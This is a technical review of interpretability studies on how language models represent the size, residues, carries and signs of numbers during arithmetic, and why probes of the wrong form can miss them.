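A longer period leaves fewer candidates, but a probe has to measure its angle more precisely. A residue of 91 modulo 100 leaves 91, 191, 291 and so on up to 991. If a size probe returns about 400, the plausible candidates are 291, 391 and 491, and 391 is the nearest. For a size readout s and a residue r, the nearest candidate is

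r + T × round((s − r)/T)

which here gives 91 + 100 × round(3.09) = 391. The result is right whenever the size error is below half the period, or 50 in this case.

If only the last digit is available, the error in the size readout has to stay below 5. For a true value of 391, a size readout of 400 is 9 too high, so the formula gives 401. The reconstructed number is wrong even though the size readout is reasonable and the last digit is exactly right.

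The chance of success follows from the median size errors of 2.3% and 19% that Yuchi and colleagues measured, again assuming normally distributed log errors. For a true result of 391 and a correctly read residue, it is:

| Known residue | Size error allowed | 2.3% median error | 19% median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Modulo 10 | 5 | 30% | 4% |
| Modulo 100 | 50 | over 99.9% | 38% |

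The benefit shrinks as numbers get larger. Even a perfect residue modulo 100 identifies a number only if the size estimate is within 50 of it. At 39,100, that requires the same relative precision as being within 0.5 at 391, so the better size probe would identify the number only 3% of the time.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows how a real model behaves when one of these components is missing. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February without writing the 14. To reveal this intermediate sum, they took the hidden state's values along a small set of directions at layer 18 and copied them into a run on an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, the model then wrote the sum from the month question or that sum plus 100. When the model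 had named the wrong month, the copied values still produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

The transplant raised the probability of both 14 and 114, which have the same residue modulo 100, as would be expected if it carried a residue but not the number's size. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds place because sums of months never get that large. For weekdays, the model mainly uses periods of 2, 5 and 10, which can't distinguish 6 from 16 or 26.

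Removing a short period has a different effect. Two neurons in layer 18 respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and when Feucht and colleagues switched off only those two, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it. The period-10 feature is enough, in theory, to determine whether a number is odd or even, but it places neighbouring numbers only 36 degrees apart. The period-2 feature places them 180 degrees apart, so it helps to rule out errors of 1. Without any residues, only the size would remain, and half of the better size probe's readouts for 391 would fall between about 382 and 400.

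All the periods in these experiments were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, although months repeat every 12, weekdays every 7 and hours every 24. The period of 100 had a clear role only in ordinary addition. The same group of 28 neurons handled both ordinary addition and calendar questions, and switching it off lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the residues directly. For "four months after March", they moved the features from 7 to 6, which should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, so the periodic features influence the answer. They don't fully determine it, because the change worked only after the researchers made the features ten times larger than normal, and it largely failed for some questions, including "three months after January".

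### When residues are readable

A repeating pattern in a model's number vectors doesn't guarantee that a probe can read residues from them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculated the Fourier spectrum of the token embeddings for 0 to 999 in many kinds of model. All the spectra had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, including those of word vectors that predate large language models. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the training text had these spikes, presumably because round numbers are more common. That list contains only one frequency per number, from which one can infer very little about the number's last digit.

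A spike at period 10 means that the average embeddings for the ten possible last digits differ. Fu and colleagues prove that without any such difference, no linear probe can beat chance. They also prove that the difference alone isn't enough, because the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit may vary so much that the groups overlap.

The proof uses the form n = r + 10m for each number, where r is the last digit, so 391 has r = 1 and m = 39. The number's embedding is the single value A × r + B × m. With A = 1 and B = 0.001, every number below 1,000 that ends in 1 has a value between 1 and 1.1, so the last digit is easy to read. With A = B = 1, the numbers 373, 382, 391 and 400 all have the value 40. The average values for the ten last digits are as far apart as before, so the spike has the same height, but a value of 40 is compatible with any last digit.

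The same thing happens in trained models. Fu and colleagues trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text and scored their probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probe for the last digit scored 85, or about 87% accuracy, on the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger spike at period 10, but its probe scored no better than chance.

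When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn with the original frequencies, the transformer's spikes remained but the accuracy of its probes fell to chance. Probes for residues modulo 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance accuracy in all the networks. In larger released models, with up to 671 billion parameters, residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfectly readable. All these measurements used vectors for written numbers, which are an easier case than results the model has to calculate.

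### Sinusoidal probes

Periodic features can also be used to read a whole number at once. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that scores every candidate n from 0 to 999:

score(n) = (W_out s(n)) · (W_in h)

Here s(n) is a fixed list of sine and cosine values for n, h is the model's vector, and the two learned matrices convert both to 100 dimensions so that the probe can compare them. The probe outputs the candidate with the highest score. A model has only one embedding for each number, so an ordinary classifier can't learn to recognise a number that is missing from its training set. The sinusoidal probe can recognise such a number because a formula supplies s(n) for every number.

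One study compared a sinusoidal probe with a linear probe for the number's value, a linear probe for its logarithm, and a version of the sinusoidal probe that uses binary digits in place of waves. On embeddings from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, the sinusoidal probe did best overall and was almost perfect for most models. It scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers, so its flexibility doesn't explain the result. Earlier researchers had inferred from the low accuracy of linear probes that models store numbers imprecisely.

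The comparison puts the linear probes at a disadvantage because their outputs had to round to the exact integer. A readout can be within 2% of the correct value and still almost never round to it, as the calculations for log-scale probes showed.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extends the method from embeddings to hidden states. Its probe learns the period, height and starting point of each wave instead of using a fixed list. The numbers appeared in ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking, and the test numbers were not in the training set. Across six models, accuracy was above 90% at most layers and dropped mainly at the first and last. A probe trained at one middle layer of a small Llama model worked at most of its other layers. But probes trained only on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary sentences.

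The word "universal" in the title is based partly on the models' embeddings, which share the same 63 strongest frequencies. But all the models came from three families that give each number from 0 to 999 its own token. The study also excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B, the only model whose embeddings did not follow the sinusoidal pattern in earlier work by Kadlčík and colleagues.

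### Residues of a calculated sum

Most of these probes read a number that is already in the prompt. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, looked for the residues of a sum just before the model writes it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition in two ways. One was ordinary training on text. The other added periodic features to the input numbers and trained the hidden states to represent properties such as size, digit positions and carries. The researchers then fitted linear probes for points on a circle, using 12,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and tested them on pairs held out from fitting:

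| Residue of the sum | Chance | Ordinary training | Added number training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Modulo 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
| Modulo 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Modulo 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

After ordinary training, the probes could read the last digits of the two input numbers 87% and 98% of the time, but they read the last digit of the sum only slightly more often than chance. Barman and colleagues describe that digit as nearly absent. The same model still gave the exact answer to 94% of additions with numbers as long as those in its training.

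About half of the probed pairs have a sum below 1,000, which Llama 3 models write as one token. To output 391 rather than 392, the model must have the last digit available in some form by its final layer. It can do this without grouping together all the numbers that end in 1, which is the kind of pattern the circular probe measures. The low score could therefore mean that the digit became available only after the probed layer, or that the model stored the sum in a form the probe couldn't detect.

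Feucht and colleagues had more success with the same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. They could read the residues of sums from about layer 15, most clearly for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The two models differ in size and training, so neither result can be assumed to hold for language models in general.

### Why a probe of the wrong form reports a number as absent

A linear probe can fail on a hidden state that determines the number exactly. Suppose the state holds a number from 0 to 99 only as positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the period-100 circle is enough to identify the number. But a linear probe for the value has to approximate a straight line with a weighted sum of sines and cosines of these periods, and the best fit explains only 62% of the variance. Its typical error is about 18, so it would almost always fail an exact-match test.

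Conversely, if the state stores a number exactly along a straight line, a linear probe can recover its exact value but not whether it is odd or even. Odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and a linear classifier can split the line at only one point, so its accuracy would be close to 50%. A circular digit probe would fail for a similar reason, because a linear function of the value can't follow a repeating wave.

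OLMo 2 32B may be a real example. The sinusoidal probe of Kadlčík and colleagues did poorly on its embeddings, yet the model made errors on only 0.05% of additions with numbers below 500. The model receives the numbers only through these embeddings, so they must distinguish the numbers in some way other than the sinusoidal pattern this probe is built to detect.

The choice of a probe's target can matter as much as the choice of its formula. In the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained, the probe for a number's last digit was right about 87% of the time, while the probe they trained directly on the number's residue modulo 5 was right only about 71% of the time. The last digit determines that residue, so using the first probe's output to calculate it would be right at least about 87% of the time. A likely reason for the gap is that digits with the same residue modulo 5, such as 1 and 6,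 lie at opposite points of the circle with period 10, where a linear probe can't easily group them.

The results of Barman and colleagues show a similar effect. After the added number training, the direct probe for the sum's last digit was right 84.8% of the time. Probes for the sum's residues modulo 2 and modulo 5, using the same hidden states, were right 100% and 95.8% of the time. These two residues determine the last digit, so combining the probes would give the correct digit about 96% of the time.

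Vocabulary projection, too, can miss information in the hidden state. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* also tested numbers that span several tokens. From the hidden state at the last token, a sinusoidal probe recovered the preceding token 99% of the time. The tuned lens, a version of vocabulary projection with a trained correction for each layer, recovered it only about 50% of the time.

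Even a probe with a suitable form misses some results. In the same study, sinusoidal probes for the products of multiplications failed to find the correct product in 26% of the cases where the model went on to write it, and found it in 26% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong. A step count based on these probes would omit some results that the model had and include others that never reached its answer.

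## How rough size and exact digits combine during arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues (2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and later steps combine the two. In a model that works this way, an approximate intermediate value is a normal part of an exact calculation.

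### Two paths to one sum

The researchers approximated the model's computation with a large set of features, each active when the text has a particular property, and mapped which features activate which others. To identify the arithmetic features, they recorded the features' activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

On the rough path for 36 + 59, a feature for adding a number near 57 activates a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, a feature for numbers ending in 9 activates a lookup feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together point to 95.

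This is the nearest-candidate rule that rebuilt 391 from a size and a residue. A probe that read only the rough path would return about 92, which is 3% too low even though the calculation is correct.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, the model predicts the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, with the last digit matching the new sum and the decade unchanged.

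Haiku uses the same features when a sum is only an intermediate result. For example, it correctly completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the output towards 9, but they also activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Features that respond to the type of expression determine which effect is stronger.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace for that conversation contained the same estimate and lookup features as before. Someone counting steps from the written explanation would look for a 15 and a carried 1, but neither appears in the traced calculation.

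Lindsey and colleagues chose prompts on which their method gave clear results, and they say it failed on many others. The trace is good evidence that a model can combine a rough path with an exact one, but it doesn't show how often models do so.

### Neurons for ranges, remainders and digits

Single neurons in open models have similar roles. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to the remainder when the result is divided by a particular number, or to the range of one of the input numbers.

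None of these neurons identifies 158 by itself. Suppose that one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, a second raises the scores of results with remainder 3 modulo 5, and a third raises the scores of even results. Of the 31 numbers in the range, six have the right remainder, and three of those are even: 158, 168 and 178. A few more range neurons with different boundaries would give 158 the highest total score.

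About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on an operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple rule, though a match required only 60% overlap between the prompts that most strongly activated a neuron and the prompts covered by the rule.

*Modular Arithmetic* groups neurons by the digit position they respond to. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers copied the units group's activity during 261 + 512 = 773 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. The output became 573, which has the units digit of 773 and the hundreds and tens digits of 578. Across 200 pairs of additions, such swaps produced exactly the intended number 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. On average, about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons in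 the 8B model belong to one of these groups.

The two accounts may describe the same neurons. In a small check, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group, and a neuron for even results was in the units group.

None of these additions involved a carry. In a follow-up, the researchers copied the units group's activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 = 12, into the run on 347 + 231. If the units group also encoded the carry, the answer should have changed from 578 to 582. Probability moved mostly to 572 instead, so another mechanism probably handles carries.

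### Carries as a rounded-down estimate

A model that writes numbers from left to right needs the carry into a column before it has written any of the columns that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that the model estimates this carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds down. They call the quantity the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

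Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is the whole part of Φ.

A column's carry potential is the total of everything to its right, measured in units of that column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the digits add up to 5 in the hundreds column, 14 in the tens and 11 in the units. The carry potential for the hundreds is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which is the same as (23 + 92 + 36) / 100. The carry is 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6, as in the full sum, 651. An approximate carry potential is usually enough to get the digit right.

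In the noisy quantization model, the network's estimate of Φ contains a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The network then rounds the noisy estimate down to get its carry. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(wrong carry) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the correct whole number, and the second covers those that reach the next one.

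Wen and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.05 for Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. At Φ = 1.51, the nearest whole number is almost ten standard deviations away, so an error is practically impossible. If the last number in the example is 183 instead of 136, then 23 + 92 + 83 = 198 and Φ = 1.98. An error of 0.02, which is 1% of Φ and 0.4 standard deviations, is then enough to reach 2. The chance of that is 34%, and the model would then write 798 instead of 698.

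The fitted σ rose to 0.12 for four addends and 0.25 for five. The formula then gives these chances of a wrong carry:

| Distance from Φ to the nearest whole number | Three addends | Four addends | Five addends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34% | 43% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| 0.25 | under 0.001% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.50 | practically 0 | under 0.01% | 5% |

The predicted error rate is high when Φ is a whole number and low in between. The measured error rate of Qwen3-4B followed this pattern, and the formula fitted it with an R² of 0.80. At the fifth digit of the answer, 93% of the wrong digits were off by exactly one, which is the error a wrong carry would cause. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, with an R² of at least 0.70.

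The formula describes where errors occur better than how many there are. If fractional parts are spread evenly, a σ of 0.05 gives a wrong carry for about 4% of digits. If those errors were independent, roughly two-thirds of the sums would be entirely correct, but Qwen3-4B got only 28% right. So either some errors have another cause, or the noise is larger on some problems than on others.

### Right and wrong digits in one hidden state

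When a model writes a wrong digit, the correct one can sometimes still be read from its activations. Wen and colleagues trained linear probes on the final layer of Qwen3-4B, just before the fifth digit of the answer. One probe predicted the digit the model was about to write with 98.81% accuracy, and another predicted the correct digit from the same vector with 94.85% accuracy.

The usefulness of the second figure depends on how many test problems the model got wrong, because the model's digit and the correct digit are the same whenever the model is right. In a stricter test, a small nonlinear probe for the correct digit overruled the model and repaired 32% of the wrong digits. This probe therefore missed the right digit in most of the model's errors.

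A second correction method computed each answer digit from two probes, one reading the last digit of the column's sum and the other reading the carry potential. It repaired 44% of the model's wrong digits but changed 6% of the correct ones. Most of these new errors probably came from potentials close to a whole number, where a small error in the probe changes the carry. The researchers therefore kept the model's digit if it was consistent with any potential within 0.1 of the estimate. With an estimate of 1.96, for example, carries of both 1 and 2 were acceptable. This version repaired 30% of the wrong digits and changed fewer than 2% of the correct ones, raising overall digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%.

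The method was less accurate at reading the carry from the hidden state than at reading the column sum. It reached 96.0% accuracy when the researchers supplied the true carry and read only the column sum, and 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum and read only the carry.

They also shifted final-layer states along the line from a typical carry of 1 to a typical carry of 2. States close to a whole-number potential changed their output digit after a smaller shift than states in between. In one case with Φ = 1.96, the model had wrongly written 5, and a shift of 0.1 changed the digit back to 4. A correct case with Φ = 1.62 needed a shift of 0.5 to change from 4 to 5. But the line also runs from one output digit to the next, and only the output step follows this layer. The test therefore supports a continuous scale between neighbouring digits but gives little evidence about how earlier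 layers calculate the carry.

During addition in Qwen3-4B, column sums and carry potentials both became readable to trained probes at layer 24 of 36, so the rough part does not come first. Vocabulary projection recovered little of the answer digit until layer 30, so relying on it would have missed six layers in which the probes already worked.

### Multiplication errors of about 1%

Size and digits separate more clearly in multiplication, where models often get one right without the other. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) reported in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* that Llama 2 and Mistral 7B assigned a high probability to the correct first digit of a product and a low probability to the correct last digit. They ran each problem many times with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the probability of the correct digit.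 On products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2 13B gave the correct first digit a probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit 0.13.

With the usual methods of multiplication, the last digit of a product is much easier to find than the first. In 592 × 392 = 232,064, the last digit depends only on 2 × 2, while the first depends in principle on the whole calculation. The researchers suggest that the models round the numbers internally, since 600 × 400 = 240,000 already gives the correct first digit.

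The models' confidence in the last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 when the researchers supplied all the correct digits before it, although the last digit can be calculated without them. The length of the number may explain part of the rise. On 592 × 392, the models most commonly ended the number where the sixth digit should have been, so their answers were often one digit too short. A five-digit answer that starts with the correct 2 is about ten times too small, so the first digit alone doesn't determine the answer's size.

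Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small recent models on 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one-digit pairs to three digits by four. Qwen3.5-2B answered 56.4% correctly, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. That average means at most 22% of the wrong answers can be off by more than 5%, so a 5% tolerance accepts at least 90% of all the model's answers, compared with 56% for exact matching.

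The small relative errors are consistent with a model that tracks size well, but they also follow from the wrong digits being low ones. If the tens digit of a product of 3,000 is off by 2, the error is about 0.7%, regardless of how the model arrived at the other digits.

Of the 3,542 wrong tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit, meaning both were even or both were odd. Random wrong digits would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine wrong options have the right parity. When only the tens digit is wrong and its parity is right, the answer is off by a multiple of 20. If the correct answer is 391, for example, such errors include 371 and 351, which leave the same remainder as 391 when divided by 20. Feucht and colleagues found features with a period of 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, and a similar feature in Qwen could produce these errors. Bolton and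 colleagues examined only the outputs, so this explanation is untested.

The effect was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, although that model was slightly more accurate overall. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B were at chance (45.2% and 44.0%). Both solved fewer than 30% of the problems, so they may have been guessing too often for a pattern to appear. Llama also puts up to three digits in one token, but separating the digits with spaces did not produce the effect.

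Qwen3.5-2B's errors were different in the highest columns of the longest products, where most wrong digits were off by one (64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column). These errors resemble the carry errors in addition, but the noisy quantization model did not fit multiplication. On products of two-digit numbers, its best fit had an R² of −1.74, worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. Bolton and colleagues point out that the carry potential reaches 17 in 99 × 99 but stays below 3 with three addends. If the noise grows with the potential, as it would on a logarithmic scale, a single σ could not describe it.

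### Running sums

A model can also hold the rough and exact parts in one number. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers, writing the last digit first. The training examples at first included written intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed until only the problem and the answer were left. The network reached 100% accuracy, while the same network trained without the written steps got fewer than 1% of the products right.

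Working from right to left, each column of a long multiplication has a running sum, which consists of the digit products that belong in the column plus the carry from the column before. Its remainder modulo 10 is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry. For 23 × 17:

| Column | Running sum | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 × 7 = 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Tens | 2 × 7 + 3 × 1 + 2 = 19 | 9 | 1 |
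| Hundreds | 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 0 |

Linear probes read the running sums much more accurately from the successful network than from the other one. An approximate readout can be partly useful here too. A probe that returns 18 instead of 19 for the tens column gives the right carry but the wrong digit, while one that returns 20 gets both wrong. A count based only on 23 × 17 = 391 would miss the running sums 21 and 19, as well as the partial products 340 and 51.

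The successful network prepared its digit products in advance. In the first layer, attention heads at earlier tokens each picked out one digit from each number, and the second layer read from those tokens when it needed the products. Each of these heads outputs a weighted sum of the two digits' vectors, so it passes on the pair of digits, and a later nonlinear step has to multiply them.

The network trained without written steps learned the first three digits and the last one but never the middle four. It got about 81% of digits right but almost no complete products. When Bai and colleagues added a training objective that made the network predict the running sums, accuracy rose to 99% without any written steps.

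### From rough to exact across layers

In Gemma 4 12B, rough information about a product becomes readable before the exact product does. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tested products of a number up to 99 and a single digit. One probe read a periodic feature whose period is long enough to cover the whole range of products, so the feature gives a product's approximate size. This probe already worked at layers where a probe for the exact product rarely ranked the right number first, though it often had that number among its top few candidates. The exact probe's accuracy rose sharply around layer 35 of 48.

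The way the researchers measured this order may partly explain it. Close answers count as correct for the rough probe but not for the exact one, so a single estimate that gradually became more precise would pass the rough test first. That would still be refinement, but a more serious possibility is that the rough probe used only the two input numbers. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a linear probe can estimate a product's size from the sizes of the factors even if the model has not multiplied them. An input-only baseline like Merin's would show how much of the early signal reflects the product rather than the inputs.

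The running sums also affected the output at different layers. The units product, such as 7 × 8 = 56 in 47 × 8, had its clearest effect around layer 36. The next running sum, here 4 × 8 + 5 = 37, had a weaker effect over more of the later layers. In a controlled test, swapping this second sum between problems transferred it almost perfectly, but the model wrote the other problem's complete answer much less often.

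### Digits held for later

Juan and colleagues looked more closely at addition and subtraction problems with answers from 0 to 99. Gemma 4 writes one digit per token, so just before the answer it only has to predict the tens digit. They found that 22 directions at layer 43 were enough to control the answer. Replacing a hidden state's values along these directions with those from another problem made the model write the other problem's answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the task.

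The researchers split the 22 directions into nine that influence which digit comes next and 13 that have no direct effect on the scores of the ten digits. To find out what the 13 do, they took pairs of problems whose answers share a first digit, such as 52 and 57, and gave the nine directions their values from the first problem and the 13 their values from the second. The model wrote the second answer (57 in this example) in 69% of cases and the first in 4%. In a separate test, they supplied the shared first digit, and the model's second digit matched the answer whose values the 13 directions received 77.6% of the time.

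The model therefore already holds the second digit in a form that it can use one token later. A vocabulary projection at that layer could show a 5 but not the 7, because the 13 directions do not affect the digit scores. The projection would recover the number only to the nearest ten, even though the hidden state contains the whole number.

It is less clear how far ahead models prepare their digits. *Modular Arithmetic* studied three-digit sums in Gemma 2 9B, which also writes numbers one digit at a time. Just before the answer, many neurons responded to the hundreds digit, some responded to the tens digit in a few layers, and none passed the threshold for the units digit. The model still got 98.5% of the sums right, so it must have worked out the units digit at a later token.

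The periodic features that identify last digits also differ in importance between models. Juan and colleagues ranked the directions that control the answer by how closely each matched periodic features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 closest recovered 84% of the full effect on the answer. In Gemma 4 12B, the 11 closest recovered 23%, the other 11 recovered 7%, and only both sets together produced the full effect. Gemma's hidden states visibly contain circles for the last digit, but moving the position on these circles almost never changed the answer as intended. A circular probe could therefore return the right digit from a pattern that contributes little to the answer.

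### Early stage, component, or all there is

A probe might return about 400 for 391, the unwritten intermediate product in 23 × 17 − 100. This rough value may be an early stage in computing the exact one, as the multiplication results from Gemma 4 suggest, or one component of a result whose digits the model represents elsewhere, as in Haiku. The model may also have nothing more precise, which is the only case where the readout describes everything the model represents about the step.

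If 400 is an early stage in computing 391, readouts from later layers should move closer to 391, and a probe for the exact number should eventually succeed. This pattern should hold across many problems, with the rough probe reaching its best accuracy at an earlier layer than the exact probe. Searching all layers would then find the exact result, and accepting answers within a tolerance band would mainly detect it at an earlier layer.

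If rough size is stored separately from the digits, a size probe might never get closer to the intermediate number 391 than 400, while a digit probe on the same state, or on one at another position, returns the final digit, 1. Interventions could confirm that the two parts are independent. Replacing only the digit information with that of 394 should change the final answer from 291 to 294, and replacing only the size information with that of 491 should change it to 391. An exact-match rule applied to the size probe would always reject the step, even though the size and the digits together give the exact number.

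To conclude that the model has only the rough value, a researcher would need to show that digit and residue probes of several forms do no better than a probe that sees only the input digits, at every layer and position before the answer. If the subtraction starts from a value with a typical error of 2%, the model's final answers should also scatter around 291, with the last digit right only about one time in ten. A model that reliably writes 291 either has the missing digits somewhere or reaches the answer without computing 391.

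Another test is to swap hidden states between problems with nearly equal products, such as 23 × 17 = 391 and 28 × 14 = 392. If a state holds the exact product and the model uses it, moving that state from the second problem to the first should change the answer from 391 to 392. Moving a state that holds only the rough size should have no consistent effect. The state might also contain copies of the input digits, which could change the answer in other ways. Pairs with the same product but different factors, such as 18 × 22 and 12 × 33, which both equal 396, can check for this, because swapping their states should leave the answer unchanged if only the product matters.

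Which token positions researchers search also matters. A model that tokenizes numbers one digit at a time can compute the later digits of a written number at later tokens, but an intermediate result that it never writes has no tokens of its own. The last digit of that result must therefore be available at some position before the model needs it for the final answer.

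## The sign of a result without its size, and the reverse

A model can get the size of a result exactly right but its sign wrong. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, found many such answers when they gave eight pretrained models subtractions like 3 − 7, where the second number is larger. Pretrained models have been trained only to continue text, without the later instruction tuning that turns them into assistants.

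### Right size, missing minus sign

The subtraction problems used only numbers that each model's tokenizer stores as one token, which are 0 to 9 for Gemma 2 and Qwen3 and 0 to 999 for Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Half of the problems had a negative result, and five prompts asked for only the answer. Most models were nearly always right when the first number was larger, but seven of the eight were right less than 14% of the time when the second was larger.

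The table covers only the problems with negative results. The "ignoring sign" columns also accept answers that lack the minus sign.

| Model | Exact | Ignoring sign | Exact, five examples | Ignoring sign, five examples | Exact, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 24.9% | 0% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.7% | 33.8% | 0% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 33.5% | 31.5% | 87.7% | 91.4% |
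| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 49.1% | 1.5% | 90.7% | 99.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.7% | 95.6% | 19.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 13.7% | 96.6% | 5.1% | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.4% | 36.9% | 4.9% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.4% | 72.4% | 55.1% | 90.7% | 100% |

The two OLMo models are the clearest cases of getting the size right without the sign. Guessing can't explain their results, because always answering 1, the most common difference between two numbers up to 999, would give the right size only 0.2% of the time. With single digits, always answering 1 would give the right size in 9 of 45 problems, or 20%, and Gemma 2 9B's 24.9% is barely better than that.

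Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B also did badly on addition, so they may have had trouble with the prompts themselves. With five solved examples in the prompt, every model wrote the right size in at least about 88% of problems, but the examples helped much less with the sign. With ten examples, Gemma 2 9B wrote the right size 99.6% of the time but never got the whole answer right. Qwen3 14B, the only model that usually wrote the minus sign, fell from 64% to 15%. Examples with positive answers would show the models a format without a minus sign, which might explain the drop.

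The same failure appeared when the researchers wrote the problems as −b + a, so it comes from negative answers rather than the form a − b.

It nearly disappeared in the instruction-tuned versions. Jobanputra and colleagues note that OLMo 2's tuning data include subtractions with negative results, and they suggest that the models learned from these. But the tuned models could also write up to 500 tokens, compared with 20 for the pretrained ones, so they had room to work out the answer in words.

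A pretrained model that answers 3 − 7 with 4 may have computed −4 and left out the minus sign, or it may have computed the distance between the two numbers, which has no sign. Subtracting the digits in the order given, modulo 10, would produce 6. To get 4 without computing −4, the model has to subtract 3 from 7 or use a rule that treats 3 − 7 and 7 − 3 alike. If it subtracts the smaller number from the larger, it needs to know which is larger, but it doesn't need to represent −4.

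### What a sign probe can show

Jobanputra and colleagues tested whether the models represented the missing sign internally. They trained linear probes on the final layer of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to tell positive results from negative ones. The probes were right 99.7% to 100% of the time for single-token numbers and at least 99.1% of the time for longer numbers.

These models show the reverse, with a readable sign in their hidden states but little evidence of the size. Without examples in the prompt, they wrote the right size in only 25% to 37% of problems with negative results. Their hidden states may still have contained the size, since the researchers did not probe for it. They also did not probe either OLMo model, so no model in the study clearly had both the right size in its answers and a readable sign in its hidden states.

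A model can omit the minus sign even when a probe can read the result's sign from its activations. The model writes the token with the highest score, so the minus sign's score could rise every time the result is negative and still stay below the score of some digit. A probe learns its own threshold, so it would detect the rise. Comparing the minus sign's score on 3 − 7 and 7 − 3 would test this explanation.

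The larger problem is that in a one-step subtraction, the sign of the result and the order of the operands are the same fact. A probe can output something like

(size of a) − (size of b)

and report "negative" whenever this is below zero. It then needs only the two numbers from the prompt, and the model doesn't have to subtract anything. Linear classifiers can rank two written numbers very accurately, as Yuchi and colleagues found, so near-perfect sign accuracy is not evidence that the model formed a signed result.

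If a and b are drawn independently and uniformly from the same range, the right baseline for predicting the sign of a − b is 75%, compared with 50% for a blind guess on a balanced set. A guesser can reach 75% by knowing only whether a is in the upper or lower half of the range. When a lies a fraction u of the way up the range, a − b is positive with probability u, so the better guess is right with probability max(u, 1 − u), which averages 3/4 over all u.

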